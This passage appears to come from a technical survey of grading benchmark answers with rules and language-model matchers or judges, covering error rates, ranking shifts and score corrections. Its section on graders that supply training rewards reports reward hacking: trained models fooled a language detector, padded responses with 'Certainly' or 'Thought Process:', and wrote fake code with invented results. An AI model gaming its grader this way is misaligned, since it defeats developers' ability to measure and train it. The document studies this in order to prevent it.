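A model can also grade a response without seeing a reference answer, in which case it is a judge rather than a matcher. A judge has to decide whether the response R belongs to A(Q), the set of all correct answers to the question Q, while a matcher only has to decide whether R means the same as one known member of that set. Many papers call both "LLM-as-a-judge", so readers have to check whether the prompt includes a reference answer.

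Unlike a matcher, a judge relies on its own ability to recognise a correct answer. Chandak and colleagues found that Qwen models of various sizes were about as accurate at verifying answers as at producing them, so a judge may fail on the same hard questions as the model it grades. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) measured how much a reference answer improves a judge's accuracy. With a reference, Claude Opus 4.6 was at least 95% accurate on a sample from TruthfulQA under all six prompts tried, but its accuracy fell to between 55% and 75% without one.

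For some tasks, it is better to have a judge check the answer directly than to compare it with a reference answer. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, there are infinitely many correct answers, and most of them look nothing like the reference. Checking for a loop is far easier than comparing two networks.

### Agreement on mathematics problems

Chandak and colleagues compared matchers, judges and multiple-choice scoring on the hardest level of MATH. They chose it because Math-Verify can grade the written answers by rule and the same problems exist in a multiple-choice version. Qwen2.5-7B answered the problems, and the table shows how well each method agreed with Math-Verify.

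| Method | How it works | Scott's π |
|---|---|---|
| Option likelihood | Picks the option with the highest probability after the question | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | The model sees all the options and picks one | 0.26 |
| Each option separately | The model labels each option true or false and must get all of them right | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge | Grades the written response without a reference | 0.72 |
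| Qwen3-1.7B as matcher | Compares the written response with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as matcher | Compares the written response with the reference | 0.98 |

The methods that use options test the model separately on the same problems instead of grading its written response. Their low π means that a model's result with options often differs from its result without them. In 85% of the disagreements for ordinary multiple choice, the model got the problem right with options and wrong without them.

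The judge and the matchers graded the written responses. Without the reference answer, DeepSeek-V3 agreed with Math-Verify much less than the smaller matcher did, even though DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, almost 400 times as many.

Judging each option separately put Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often disagreed about which problems it had solved.

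Math-Verify rejects some correct answers, so a π of 0.98 means that the matcher almost always agreed with Math-Verify, but not necessarily that it graded almost perfectly.

### Agreement with human graders

MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond have many answers that no mathematics program can check, so two of the paper's authors graded responses by hand. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B each answered 200 of the 800 MMLU-Pro questions used and all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions.

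The graders rated each response from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the reference. After the filtering described earlier, the results cover 493 MMLU-Pro questions with one response each and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions with four responses each.

The larger DeepSeek and Llama matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and small Qwen3 matchers came close. Judges without a reference did worse on both benchmarks, and multiple choice did worse still. More than 80% of the mistakes made by the strongest judges, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, were wrong responses that they accepted. Chandak and colleagues stress that good matchers are recent and that models from around 2023 performed poorly.

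The human graders compared each response with the reference because they could not answer many of the questions themselves. They also followed nearly the same rules as the matchers, including the 1% tolerance. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can replace a person in comparing two answers. It does not test whether the references are right, and a judge that correctly accepted an answer missing from the references would be marked wrong.

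The study also has no plain string-matching baseline, so it doesn't measure how much better a matcher performs than exact match or a substring search. Its results apply only to questions with a single correct answer. It did not test matchers on answers written to be marked correct whether or not they are.

### Rankings and costs

Replacing multiple choice with answer matching changed the ranking of the 17 models that Chandak and colleagues compared, and some of the changes were statistically significant. R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Gemma-3-27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. Several commercial models rose, including GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, perhaps because their makers had tuned them for conversation rather than for multiple-choice tests.

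The choice of matcher made much less difference. When DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-4B each graded the responses, few models changed rank, and none of these changes was significant. Chandak and colleagues saw no sign that the matchers favoured their own responses.

Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice even with DeepSeek-V3 as the matcher, and it cost less with Llama 4 Scout, which agreed best with the human graders. Most of the cost comes from generating the tested models' responses, which are shorter when there are no options to go through. A matcher always costs more than a string rule, which costs almost nothing to run.

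### Agreement with the reference and with the facts

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) provide the missing comparison with string rules in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*. They graded 998 answers that five older systems gave to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. People then labelled 400 of the answers by looking up the facts, without seeing the reference answers, and found 272 correct and 112 incorrect. The other 16 were refusals or impossible to decide.

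In the table, the error on correct answers is how far their scores fell below full marks on average, and the error on wrong answers is the average score they received. For a rule that gives only 0 or 1, these errors are the share of correct answers it rejects and the share of wrong answers it accepts. All the matchers used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| Grader | Error on correct answers | Error on wrong answers |
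|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82% | 1% |
| Reference occurs in the answer | 28% | 6% |
| BEM, a small model trained to compare answers | 15% | 40% |
| Matcher with yes-or-no verdicts | 20% | 3% |
| Matcher with a five-point scale | 16% | 7% |
| FactForm | 8% | 7% |

The yes-or-no matcher is much better than exact match but only moderately better than a substring search, and it still rejects about a fifth of the correct answers. The apparent conflict with the near-human agreement in Chandak and colleagues' study arises mainly because the two studies define a correct answer differently. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect against the dataset's references are factually correct. These answers are often mislabelled because the references are incomplete or out of date, and a matcher that follows its instructions perfectly will reject them.

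A matcher is more reliable when it accepts an answer than when it rejects one. On the 624 answers that Feng and colleagues used for development, a yes-or-no matcher wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66.

They designed FactForm to fix this. It generally accepts an answer that matches the reference. If the answer doesn't match, FactForm checks it against a short note based on Wikipedia passages. The program retrieves these passages using only the question, so that the answer cannot influence the evidence. FactForm rejected far fewer correct answers than the yes-or-no matcher but accepted more wrong ones.

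In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal questions with official answers, the model grader showed the same imbalance, rejecting 15% of GPT-4o's correct answers and accepting 3% of the wrong ones. It rejected some answers for being less detailed than the official one, even though they were consistent with it and people would have accepted them.

### When the reference is wrong

A matcher may also ignore a reference that conflicts with what it has learned. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested this with 13 models in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026). They replaced the reference answers in four datasets with wrong ones and wrote two responses to each question, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. A matcher that follows the reference should accept the first response before the swap and the second after it.

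The replacement was either a random answer of the same type, such as another person's name, or a plausible mistake. The table shows matchers' accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, before and after the swap. A matcher that always gave the same verdict would score 50%.

| Matcher | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
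| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

Most of the drop came from matchers rejecting a response that agreed with the false reference. Using larger models, more detailed instructions or examples did not help. Lee and colleagues conclude that all the models are vulnerable, but their results differ greatly between older models and reasoning models. GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on every dataset. SciQ produced the largest drops for most models. Random replacements are often absurd, whereas mistakes in real answer keys tend to be plausible.

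If the key contains a real mistake, a matcher that ignores the key can be right to reject a response that repeats the mistake. But if a response gives the true answer, a matcher that follows the key will reject it, and one that ignores the key may or may not. The verdict is unreliable in either case until someone corrects the key.

### Changing the prompt or the model

Changing the prompt can change the kind of errors a grader makes without much effect on its overall accuracy. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared prompts of different lengths for models that classify answers as accurate or not. With the shortest prompt, the models made 406 errors, 81% of them too lenient. With a long prompt that included examples, they made 475 errors, 52% of them too lenient. Overall accuracy stayed at 96% to 97%, but the number of accurate answers rejected rose from about 76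 to about 226. On cases classed as ambiguous, accuracy was only 62% to 66% whichever prompt they used.

A grader's verdicts can also vary when the prompt stays the same, so a fair test of wording has to subtract that variation. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges two equivalent instructions for each item and ran each instruction twice. In one pair, the first instruction asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the second asked whether it was "accurate". On such yes-or-no questions, judges' verdicts matched 5.7 percentage points less often when the wording changed than when the same prompt was repeated. When judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, the difference was 18.1 points. None of these judges saw a reference answer, and a model that compares answers with a reference may give more stable verdicts.

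The choice of model can matter a great deal. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared four matchers with manual labels. Cohen's κ ranged from 0.676 for Qwen3 235B to 0.920 for Qwen 3.6 Plus. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached only 0.716, although it was the most expensive of the four.

Benchmark developers should name the exact version of the model that compares answers, publish its prompt, and check its verdicts against human ones again after changing either. A model with downloadable weights is safer, because a company can withdraw a commercial model, and then nobody can repeat the grading.

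### Other languages

A language model that handles Polish should recognise *w Krakowie* as a form of *Kraków* without a lemmatiser or a list of forms. This would be an advantage in languages with many inflected forms, but neither Chandak and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues tested it, because both groups used English questions.

*BLUEX v2* (2026) offers some evidence for Portuguese. It uses a language model to check answers to Brazilian university entrance exams against a list of criteria. On 200 individual criteria, agreement between two people had a κ of 0.82, while the model's agreement with them was 0.69 and 0.64. The model's errors were mostly too lenient, unlike those of the matchers in the English studies. Grading against several criteria is harder than matching one short answer, so the language may not be the reason for the lower agreement.

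Portuguese and Korean have plenty of text for models to learn from, but there is little evidence for languages with less. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) surveyed 33 papers. Low-resource languages made up at least half of the languages in only 8 of them, and 6 of those 8 concentrated on South Asia. The developers of a benchmark in Sorbian, for example, would have to collect their own human verdicts before relying on a matcher.

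### Rules first, then a model

Exact match rarely accepts a wrong answer, so a language model only needs to check the answers that exact match rejects. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) grades answers to search questions this way. For mathematics, it compares formulas by rule and uses a model only if the reference answer is a description that no program can check.

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) shows that a language model can work well as a grader for the answers that string matching can't settle. In its check of bibliography entries written by AI agents, exact or normalised matching settled 94.1% of the fields, and a model graded the rest. The grading model agreed with a human on only 80.4% of 521 fields. But because it handled so few cases, replacing its labels with human ones in this sample changed the overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points.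 Leaving out every field it had graded did not change the ranking of the tested models.

Rules work unusually well for grading author names and years. Exact match would have settled far fewer of the conversational answers that Feng and colleagues graded, because it recognised only 18% of the correct ones.

The first rule also has to be strict. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), a model answered one question five times, each time saying it had found nothing relevant and then giving general advice that happened to include the reference answer. A substring search would accept all five answers.

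For a benchmark of short written answers, the whole procedure could look like this:

1. Extract the final answer. If the program finds none, pass the whole response to the matcher.
2. Normalise the answer, lemmatise it if the language requires this, and accept it if it equals one of the accepted answers in full.
3. For numbers and dates, let the rule reject answers too, using the tolerance in the key. If the program cannot read the answer, pass it on.
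4. Give everything else to the matcher, together with the question and all the accepted answers. Allow it to reply "unclear".
5. Have people read the unclear cases and a random sample of the matcher's other verdicts, with extra attention to rejections. If a reference looks wrong, go back to the sources.
6. Save each verdict along with the step that produced it, and publish the share that the matcher decided.

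If the matcher would accept every answer that the rule in step 2 accepts, adding the rule doesn't change the verdicts on those answers. Reaching them takes less computation, and anyone can reproduce them.

Suppose 20 models answer 1,000 questions each and the rules settle 60% of the 20,000 responses, leaving 8,000 for the matcher to grade. At 500 tokens each, it reads 4 million tokens. That would cost less than a dollar at $0.17 per million, the price of Qwen 3.6 Plus in the comparison of four matchers. Its output costs extra, especially if it reasons before each verdict. A person would need nearly seven hours to check 5% of the verdicts at a minute each, so the human check is likely to be the most expensive part of the grading.

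## Measuring how grading errors change scores and rankings

Grading errors lower or raise a score, but they change a ranking only if they affect some models more than others. A grader that rejects 10% of every model's correct answers, and accepts no wrong ones, leaves the ranking unchanged. If it rejects 3% of one model's correct answers and 20% of another's, the weaker model can rank above the stronger one.

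### The cost of fixed rules for 36 models

*BERT-as-a-Judge*, published in April 2026, measured these effects for 36 open models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters on 15 tasks: six multiple-choice tests, four reading tests with answers drawn from a given passage, and five sets of mathematics problems. The prompt included an instruction to end with a line containing "Final answer:" and the answer. A program searched for this phrase and then graded the answer by exact match for option letters, ROUGE-L for the reading tests and Math-Verify for mathematics.

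To find the program's errors, the researchers had the model Nemotron-Super-v1.5 compare every response with the reference answer, and they treated its verdicts as correct. Eleven people checked a random sample and agreed with the model on 97.5% of 3,212 annotations. Of the 80 disagreements, a third concerned ambiguous answers, 19% involved people misreading the text, and 17% involved the model misreading it. The labels are accurate enough to show that a model lost 20 points, but not to settle a difference of one or two points.

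The table separates parsing failures from matching errors. All figures are averages over the tasks of one type.

| Model and type of task | Change in score, in points | Due to parsing | Due to matching | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | down 13.3 |
| Llama-3-70B, reading | −18.4 | −0.1 | −18.3 | up 6.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B, reading | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 | down 2.1 |
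| Gemma-3-27B, multiple choice | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 | up 4.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | down 17.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | −3.2 | −0.5 | −2.7 | up 3.5 |

A model's change in rank also depends on how much other models' scores change. Llama-3-70B lost 18 points on the reading tests but rose in rank because most other models lost more. Gemma-3-27B gained almost five places on multiple choice with almost the same score. Qwen3-32B fell about 18 places on the same tests, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B rose.

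The averages also hide big differences between tasks. Qwen3-32B fell 26 places on GPQA but only one on TruthfulQA. Llama-3-70B lost 73 points on MATH and 11 on ASDiv, a set of simple word problems. Its average loss in mathematics gives equal weight to all five sets, although the two from the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025 have only 30 problems each.

A model loses points only when the program cannot read a correct answer, so the share of unreadable responses is a poor guide to the loss. The program could not read any of Llama-3-70B's responses to AIME 2025, but the model had solved only 10% of the problems, so it lost 10 points. On MATH, the program could not read 92% of the responses, but most of those were correct, so the model lost many more points. Some of the unreadable responses to hard problems may have been unfinished, since the study stopped every model at 2,048 tokens.

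Asking for only the "Final answer:" line is a poor way to avoid parsing failures. On GSM8K, this instruction cut the models' average accuracy from 73.6% to 43.1% because they could no longer write out their reasoning.

Math-Verify did not prevent matching errors either. They lowered the scores of the two largest Gemma-3 and the two largest Qwen3 models by about 26 points each on MATH, but by no more than 1 point on GSM8K, where the answers are plain numbers. In one example from MATH, Falcon-3-7B ended with the correct answer, 45, inside a `\boxed{}` command, and the program rejected it. The tool's settings may partly explain these errors, since they made a large difference in Xin's audit.

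A score can change little even when many verdicts are wrong. Llama-3-3B lost only 2.2 points on GPQA, although the program's verdict differed from the label on 10.3% of its responses. If the labels are right, the program wrongly rejected about 6% of the responses and wrongly accepted about 4%, so most of the errors cancelled out in the score.

### A trained encoder in place of the rules

The researchers also trained a text-labelling encoder with 210 million parameters to replace the rules, using about a million responses that Nemotron had labelled. Given the question, the reference answer and the response, it estimates the probability that the response is correct. The table shows how often each method agreed with Nemotron's labels.

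| Type of task | Rules | Encoder | Rules, with the encoder only when parsing fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Reading | 73.0% | 89.2% | 75.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 93.9% | 89.9% |

The last column shows why the two kinds of error are worth separating. Using the encoder only for responses that the rules cannot parse saves computation, but it barely helps on the reading tests, where most errors come from the comparison. A second grader should therefore also check answers that the rules parsed but rejected.

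Nemotron labelled both the training and test data, so the encoder may have learned some of Nemotron's mistakes. *BERT-as-a-Judge* estimates the encoder's agreement with people by assuming that Nemotron's errors are independent of the encoder's. If a share ρ of the labels is right and the encoder agrees with a share A of them, it should agree with people on ρA + (1 − ρ)(1 − A) of the responses. With ρ = 0.975, 97.7% agreement with the labels on multiple choice becomes an estimated 95.3% agreement with people. If the errors are related, the true figure could be higher or lower.

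The encoder also worked well on tasks and models that were not in its training data. On CoQA, one such reading test, it agreed with 88.2% of the labels, compared with 67.0% for the rules. Gemma-3-12B, a general model prompted to grade, agreed with slightly more of the labels on CoQA (90.0%) but fewer on SQuAD-v2 (81.1%, against 89.3% for the encoder). Having such models reason before giving a verdict did not make them more accurate.

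The encoder's accuracy depended on which model had written the answers. In mathematics, it ranged from 81.4% for Ministral-3-3B to 98.9% for the tiny SmolLM-2-135M. But SmolLM-2-135M solved few of the problems, and wrong answers are often easy to reject. Accuracy can be misleading when most answers are wrong. For example, BLEURT, an older model for comparing texts, agreed with the labels on 85% of responses to AIME 2025 but 15% of those to ARC-Easy, apparently because it rejected nearly everything. About 14% of the AIME responses were correct, compared with 85% of those to ARC-Easy.

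Accuracy differed less between languages. On a translated MMLU in 12 languages, the rules' accuracy ranged from 86.4% in Vietnamese to 89.8% in English and Portuguese. The encoder's accuracy ranged from 95.8% to 97.9%, although its training data was in English. But the answers were option letters, so this test provides little evidence about free-form answers in languages with many inflected forms.

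### Regrading the Open LLM Leaderboard

In February 2025, Hugging Face re-evaluated its public leaderboard with a new grader, Math-Verify, and the ranking changed. The mathematics part used the 1,324 hardest problems in MATH. The old program required the closing sentence, a rule that had greatly lowered Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's score. It then converted the answer into a formula and compared it with the reference.

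Math-Verify fixed errors at all three stages. The old program found no answer in "So it's \frac{1}{9}" because the required sentence was missing. It could not convert percentages, intervals or matrices into formulas. When comparing answers, it rejected 0.333333 for 1/3 and "k = 1" for 1.

With the new grader, models solved 61 more problems on average, a gain of 4.66 points, but some models gained much more. The scores of Qwen models more than doubled. Those of DeepSeek models almost tripled, because these models usually put their answers in a `\boxed{}` command, which the old program could not read. Of the seven topics, algebra scores rose the most, by 8.27 points, because algebra answers are often sets or matrices. Nvidia's AceMath models took the top places in mathematics. On the overall leaderboard, which also included other tests, the first four places stayed the same, but many models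 rose by 200 places or more.

Hugging Face compared old scores with new ones but did not check the verdicts against human labels, so the gain does not measure the new grader's accuracy. More lenient rules can also accept wrong answers. The examples leave little doubt that the old program rejected many correct answers, but someone would have to label a sample to find out how many errors remain.

### Sensitivity to the wording of the prompt

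Scoring errors can also make a model look unstable. Researchers had often found that rewording a prompt greatly changed a model's score. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the models or the scoring methods caused these changes. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of each prompt, then scored the results both with traditional methods and by using Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether each answer matched the reference.

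Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on the harder part of ARC ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 with the traditional method, with a standard deviation of 0.28 across the prompts. With the matcher, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper also says that accuracy varied by 0.17 with the matcher. This cannot be right, because a range of 0.17 over 12 prompts implies a standard deviation of at least 0.035.)

The traditional method for ARC was likelihood scoring rather than string matching, so the experiment changed both how the model answered and how the program graded the answers. The result therefore does not show that regular expressions cause such swings.

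Rankings also became more stable. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between rankings from different prompts (1 means identical rankings). Each row compares the two methods on the same models.

| Benchmark | Traditional method | Its correlation | Correlation with the matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, harder part | Likelihood scoring | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Likelihood scoring | 0.15 | 0.50 |
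| NarrativeQA, questions about stories | Word-level F1 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | Normalisation and symbolic comparison | 0.959 | 0.965 |

On MATH, carefully written rules were as stable as the matcher. Hua and colleagues conclude that rules designed for a subject can give stable results, so rule-based grading is not inherently unstable. A stable grader can still be inaccurate. For example, a grader that rejects every answer gives every model the same score with every prompt.

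The researchers had people grade 600 responses per benchmark, covering 50 questions with all 12 prompts. For 73% of the questions, the 12 responses were either all correct or all wrong. For the other 27%, correctness varied with the prompt's wording. These changes can largely cancel out across a benchmark, so the total score can stay steady even when the model answers individual questions inconsistently.

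### Auditing a grader

Benchmark authors can measure their own grader's errors with the following procedure:

1. **Test the grader on known answers.** Submit every accepted answer as if a model had written it, both alone and in the requested format. The grader should accept them all. Then submit text that cannot be right, such as an empty response, a single colon or the reference answer to another question. Language models need this test too. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which single symbols and stock phrases made Llama-3-70B accept wrong responses 80.6% of the time on average.
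2. **Draw a stratified sample.** Divide the responses by model, language, type of answer and the grader's verdict, and draw some at random from each group. A simple random sample may contain very few wrongly accepted answers, or hardly any responses in a less common language.
3. **Label the sample blind.** Have two people judge each response without seeing the grader's verdict or the model's name, and a third settle disagreements. Decide beforehand whether they should compare responses with the reference or check the facts.
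4. **Calculate the error rates for each model and language.** Let s be the share of correct answers that the grader accepts and t the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Statisticians call these sensitivity and specificity.
5. **Find the cause of each error.** Record whether extraction, comparison or the answer key was at fault. After a repair, measure s and t again on fresh responses.

A sample stratified by the grader's verdict needs weighting before s and t are calculated. Suppose a grader accepts 600 of a model's 1,000 responses, and people label 100 of the accepted responses and 100 of the rejected ones.

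| Grader's verdict | All responses | Labelled | Correct in the sample | Estimated correct among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 600 | 100 | 97 | 582 |
| Rejected | 400 | 100 | 20 | 80 |

The model gave an estimated 662 correct answers, of which the grader accepted 582, so s is 582/662, or 0.88. Of the 338 wrong answers, the grader rejected 320, so t is 0.95. The raw sample counts would give an s of 97/117, or 0.83, because the sample contains a larger share of rejected responses than the full set.

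### Correcting a score

The table above gives the model's true accuracy directly, as 66.2%. If the labels come from other responses, for instance from an earlier run of the same model, a formula can apply the measured error rates to a new score. Let a be the true accuracy and p the observed score. The grader accepts a share s of the correct answers and a share 1 − t of the wrong ones, so on average

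p = s × a + (1 − t) × (1 − a)

Solving for a gives

a = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise some false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language models used as graders, and the correction works equally well for rules. With s = 0.90, t = 0.98 and an observed score of 0.60, the corrected accuracy is 0.58/0.88, about 0.66.

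The same grader can overstate the accuracy of weak models and understate that of strong ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the observed score is too high when the true accuracy is below (1 − t)/(2 − s − t), and too low when it is above. In this example, the threshold is 0.02/0.12, or about 17%. With s = 0.90 and t = 0.70, it would be 75%.

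The correction fails if s + t = 1, because the grader then accepts correct and wrong answers equally often. It can also give impossible results, such as a negative accuracy when t = 0.98 and the observed score is 1%. A negative accuracy usually means that t is inaccurate or the sample is too small.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a language model checking transaction agents for faults found none. No correction could then recover the true fault rate without human labels. The paper adds that the error rates must be measured on the same unit as the score. Its judge caught about a fifth of the fault *patterns*, but the correction would need the share of faulty conversation *turns* that the judge caught. Similarly, error rates for single facts don't apply to a score that requires several facts per response.

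### When error rates differ between models

A grader can reverse the ranking of two models even if it almost never accepts a wrong answer. In this example, t is 0.99 for both models, but the grader often rejects model A's correct answers because of how they are phrased.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Share of correct answers accepted, s | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Observed score | 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.563 | 0.97 × 0.62 + 0.01 × 0.38 = 0.605 |
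| Corrected with the model's own s | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Corrected with the average s of 0.885 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Model A is 8 points better but appears 4 points worse. Correcting each model's score with its own error rates restores the right order. Correcting both scores with the average error rates does not, because a shared correction divides every difference between scores by s + t − 1. This number is at most 1, so the correction widens the gap between the models without changing their order.

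*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this reversal in real data. Two language models graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to the biology questions in MMLU-Pro. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method | Graded by Mistral Large | Graded by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
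| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Observed scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Both graders were much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. With Gemma 4 31B as the grader, s + t − 1 was 0.53 on Qwen's answers and 0.18 on Gemma 3's. Using the same error rates for both models made the wrong result look even more convincing. Using separate rates removed the false certainty but made the intervals too wide to be useful.

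Prediction-powered inference, in the last row, starts from the model's accuracy on a sample of its own answers that people have labelled. It then adds λ × (the grader's acceptance rate on the whole test − its acceptance rate on the sample), where λ depends on how well the grader's verdicts predict correctness. If the grader is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies mainly on the human labels. Here the method correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at almost three times the true size.

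These graders were unusually poor, and a good matcher with a reference answer would do much better. But shared error rates also gave the wrong model a clear lead in a mathematics comparison where the true difference was only 0.3 points, even though s + t − 1 was similar for both models under the better grader. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring error rates separately for each model and treating close results with caution.

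### Uncertainty in the error rates

Because s and t come from a limited number of labels, a corrected score is less certain than it looks. If a grader accepts none of 30 wrong answers, for example, it could still accept almost 10% of wrong answers in general. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give an approximate variance that accounts for this. With n responses in the test, and labels for m₁ correct and m₀ wrong answers, it is

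[p(1 − p)/n + a² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − a)² × t(1 − t)/m₀] / (s + t − 1)²

The three terms in the square brackets come from the test, s and t. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the corrected score. For small samples, the paper adds a few imaginary successes and failures to the counts so that a grader with no observed errors does not appear perfect.

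In the earlier example, s = 0.90, t = 0.98 and the observed score is 0.60. If the test has 1,000 questions and people labelled 100 correct and 100 wrong answers to estimate s and t, the corrected accuracy is 65.9%, give or take 5.7 points. Treating s and t as exact would give a margin of 3.5 points, which is too small.

In this case, most of the added uncertainty comes from s, so it pays to label more correct answers than wrong ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each first and then choosing the ratio

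m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − t)/(1 − s))

Here the ratio is about 0.3. Of 200 labels, about 154 should go to correct answers and 46 to wrong ones, which reduces the margin to 5.2 points. Since nobody knows in advance which answers are correct, the grader's verdicts can serve as a reasonable guide when drawing the sample.

Having people grade a random sample may be better than correcting the automatic score. With 200 labels and a true accuracy of 66%, this gives a margin of error of 6.6 points, only slightly wider than the corrected score's. If s and t are equal, the correction can beat human grading with the same number of labels only if both are above about 0.85, even with an unlimited test set. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven language models as judges of users' preferences in Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human grading.

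Resampling is an alternative to the variance formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it after GPT-5.4 had judged whether pairs of points from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On labelled pairs, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar ones and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. A program repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a new selection of papers and new values of s and t that fitted these counts, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The method still assumes that the error rates are the same for all 65,704 pairs.

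### Graders that supply the training reward

Errors can do more harm if the grader also supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. Unlike in a test, the model's responses change in reaction to the grader, so the model can learn to produce whatever the grader wrongly accepts.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on decimal arithmetic and added known errors to a perfect grader. Random errors mostly slowed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a common format did too, because the models learned to avoid that format. When the grader rejected all English answers, one model switched to Chinese, while the other learned to fool the language detector.

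Wrongly accepting answers had worse effects. When the grader accepted any response containing "Certainly", the model began its responses with that word and stopped improving too early. When the accepted word was "python", the model wrote imitation computer code with made-up results. Gupta and Joshi report that this behavior cut its accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with the perfect grader.

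Error rates measured before training did not predict the outcome. Accepting answers close to the correct number made progress stall. When Egashira and colleagues accepted close answers only on one side of the correct number, the grader made fewer errors at first, but the models ended up worse, apparently because they learned to overestimate or underestimate. Using the perfect grader in one step out of ten was enough to prevent most of the stalling, but "python" required it in every second step.

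The experiments used artificial errors, but Gupta and Joshi describe the same pattern with a language model as the grader. The grader tended to accept stock openings, and after training, 94% of the trained model's responses consisted of the words "Thought Process:". The evidence covers a narrow range of models, though, since 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model. Developers who train with a grader should measure its errors on the model's responses throughout training and track progress with a separate, more reliable grader.

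### What to report with a score

Readers need enough information to repeat the grading and to judge how far errors could have moved the result. Fiedler and Gupta and Joshi both propose checklists, the latter for training. For a benchmark of written answers, the most useful items are:

- **Responses:** the exact prompt, the sampling settings, the length limit and the share of responses that reached it.
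- **Grader:** the version of the program and answer key, the extraction patterns, the normalisation steps, the tolerances and, for a model matcher, its exact version and prompt.
- **Verdicts:** separate counts for correct answers, wrong answers, responses without a readable answer and cases where the grader returned no verdict.
- **Errors:** s and t for each model and language, the number of labels behind them, how the authors drew the sample and how well the people who labelled it agreed.
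- **Uncertainty:** an interval for each score and for each important difference between models, with a note on whether it includes the uncertainty in s and t. If two models answered the same questions, the calculation for their difference should keep the pairs together.
- **Data:** the saved responses and verdicts, so that others can apply a better grader later without running the models again.

Authors should publish the observed score even if they prefer the corrected one. The result from the earlier example could read "The model scored 65.9% (95% interval 60% to 72%), corrected from an observed 60.0%. In an audit of this model's answers, the grader accepted 90 of 100 correct answers and 2 of 100 wrong ones."
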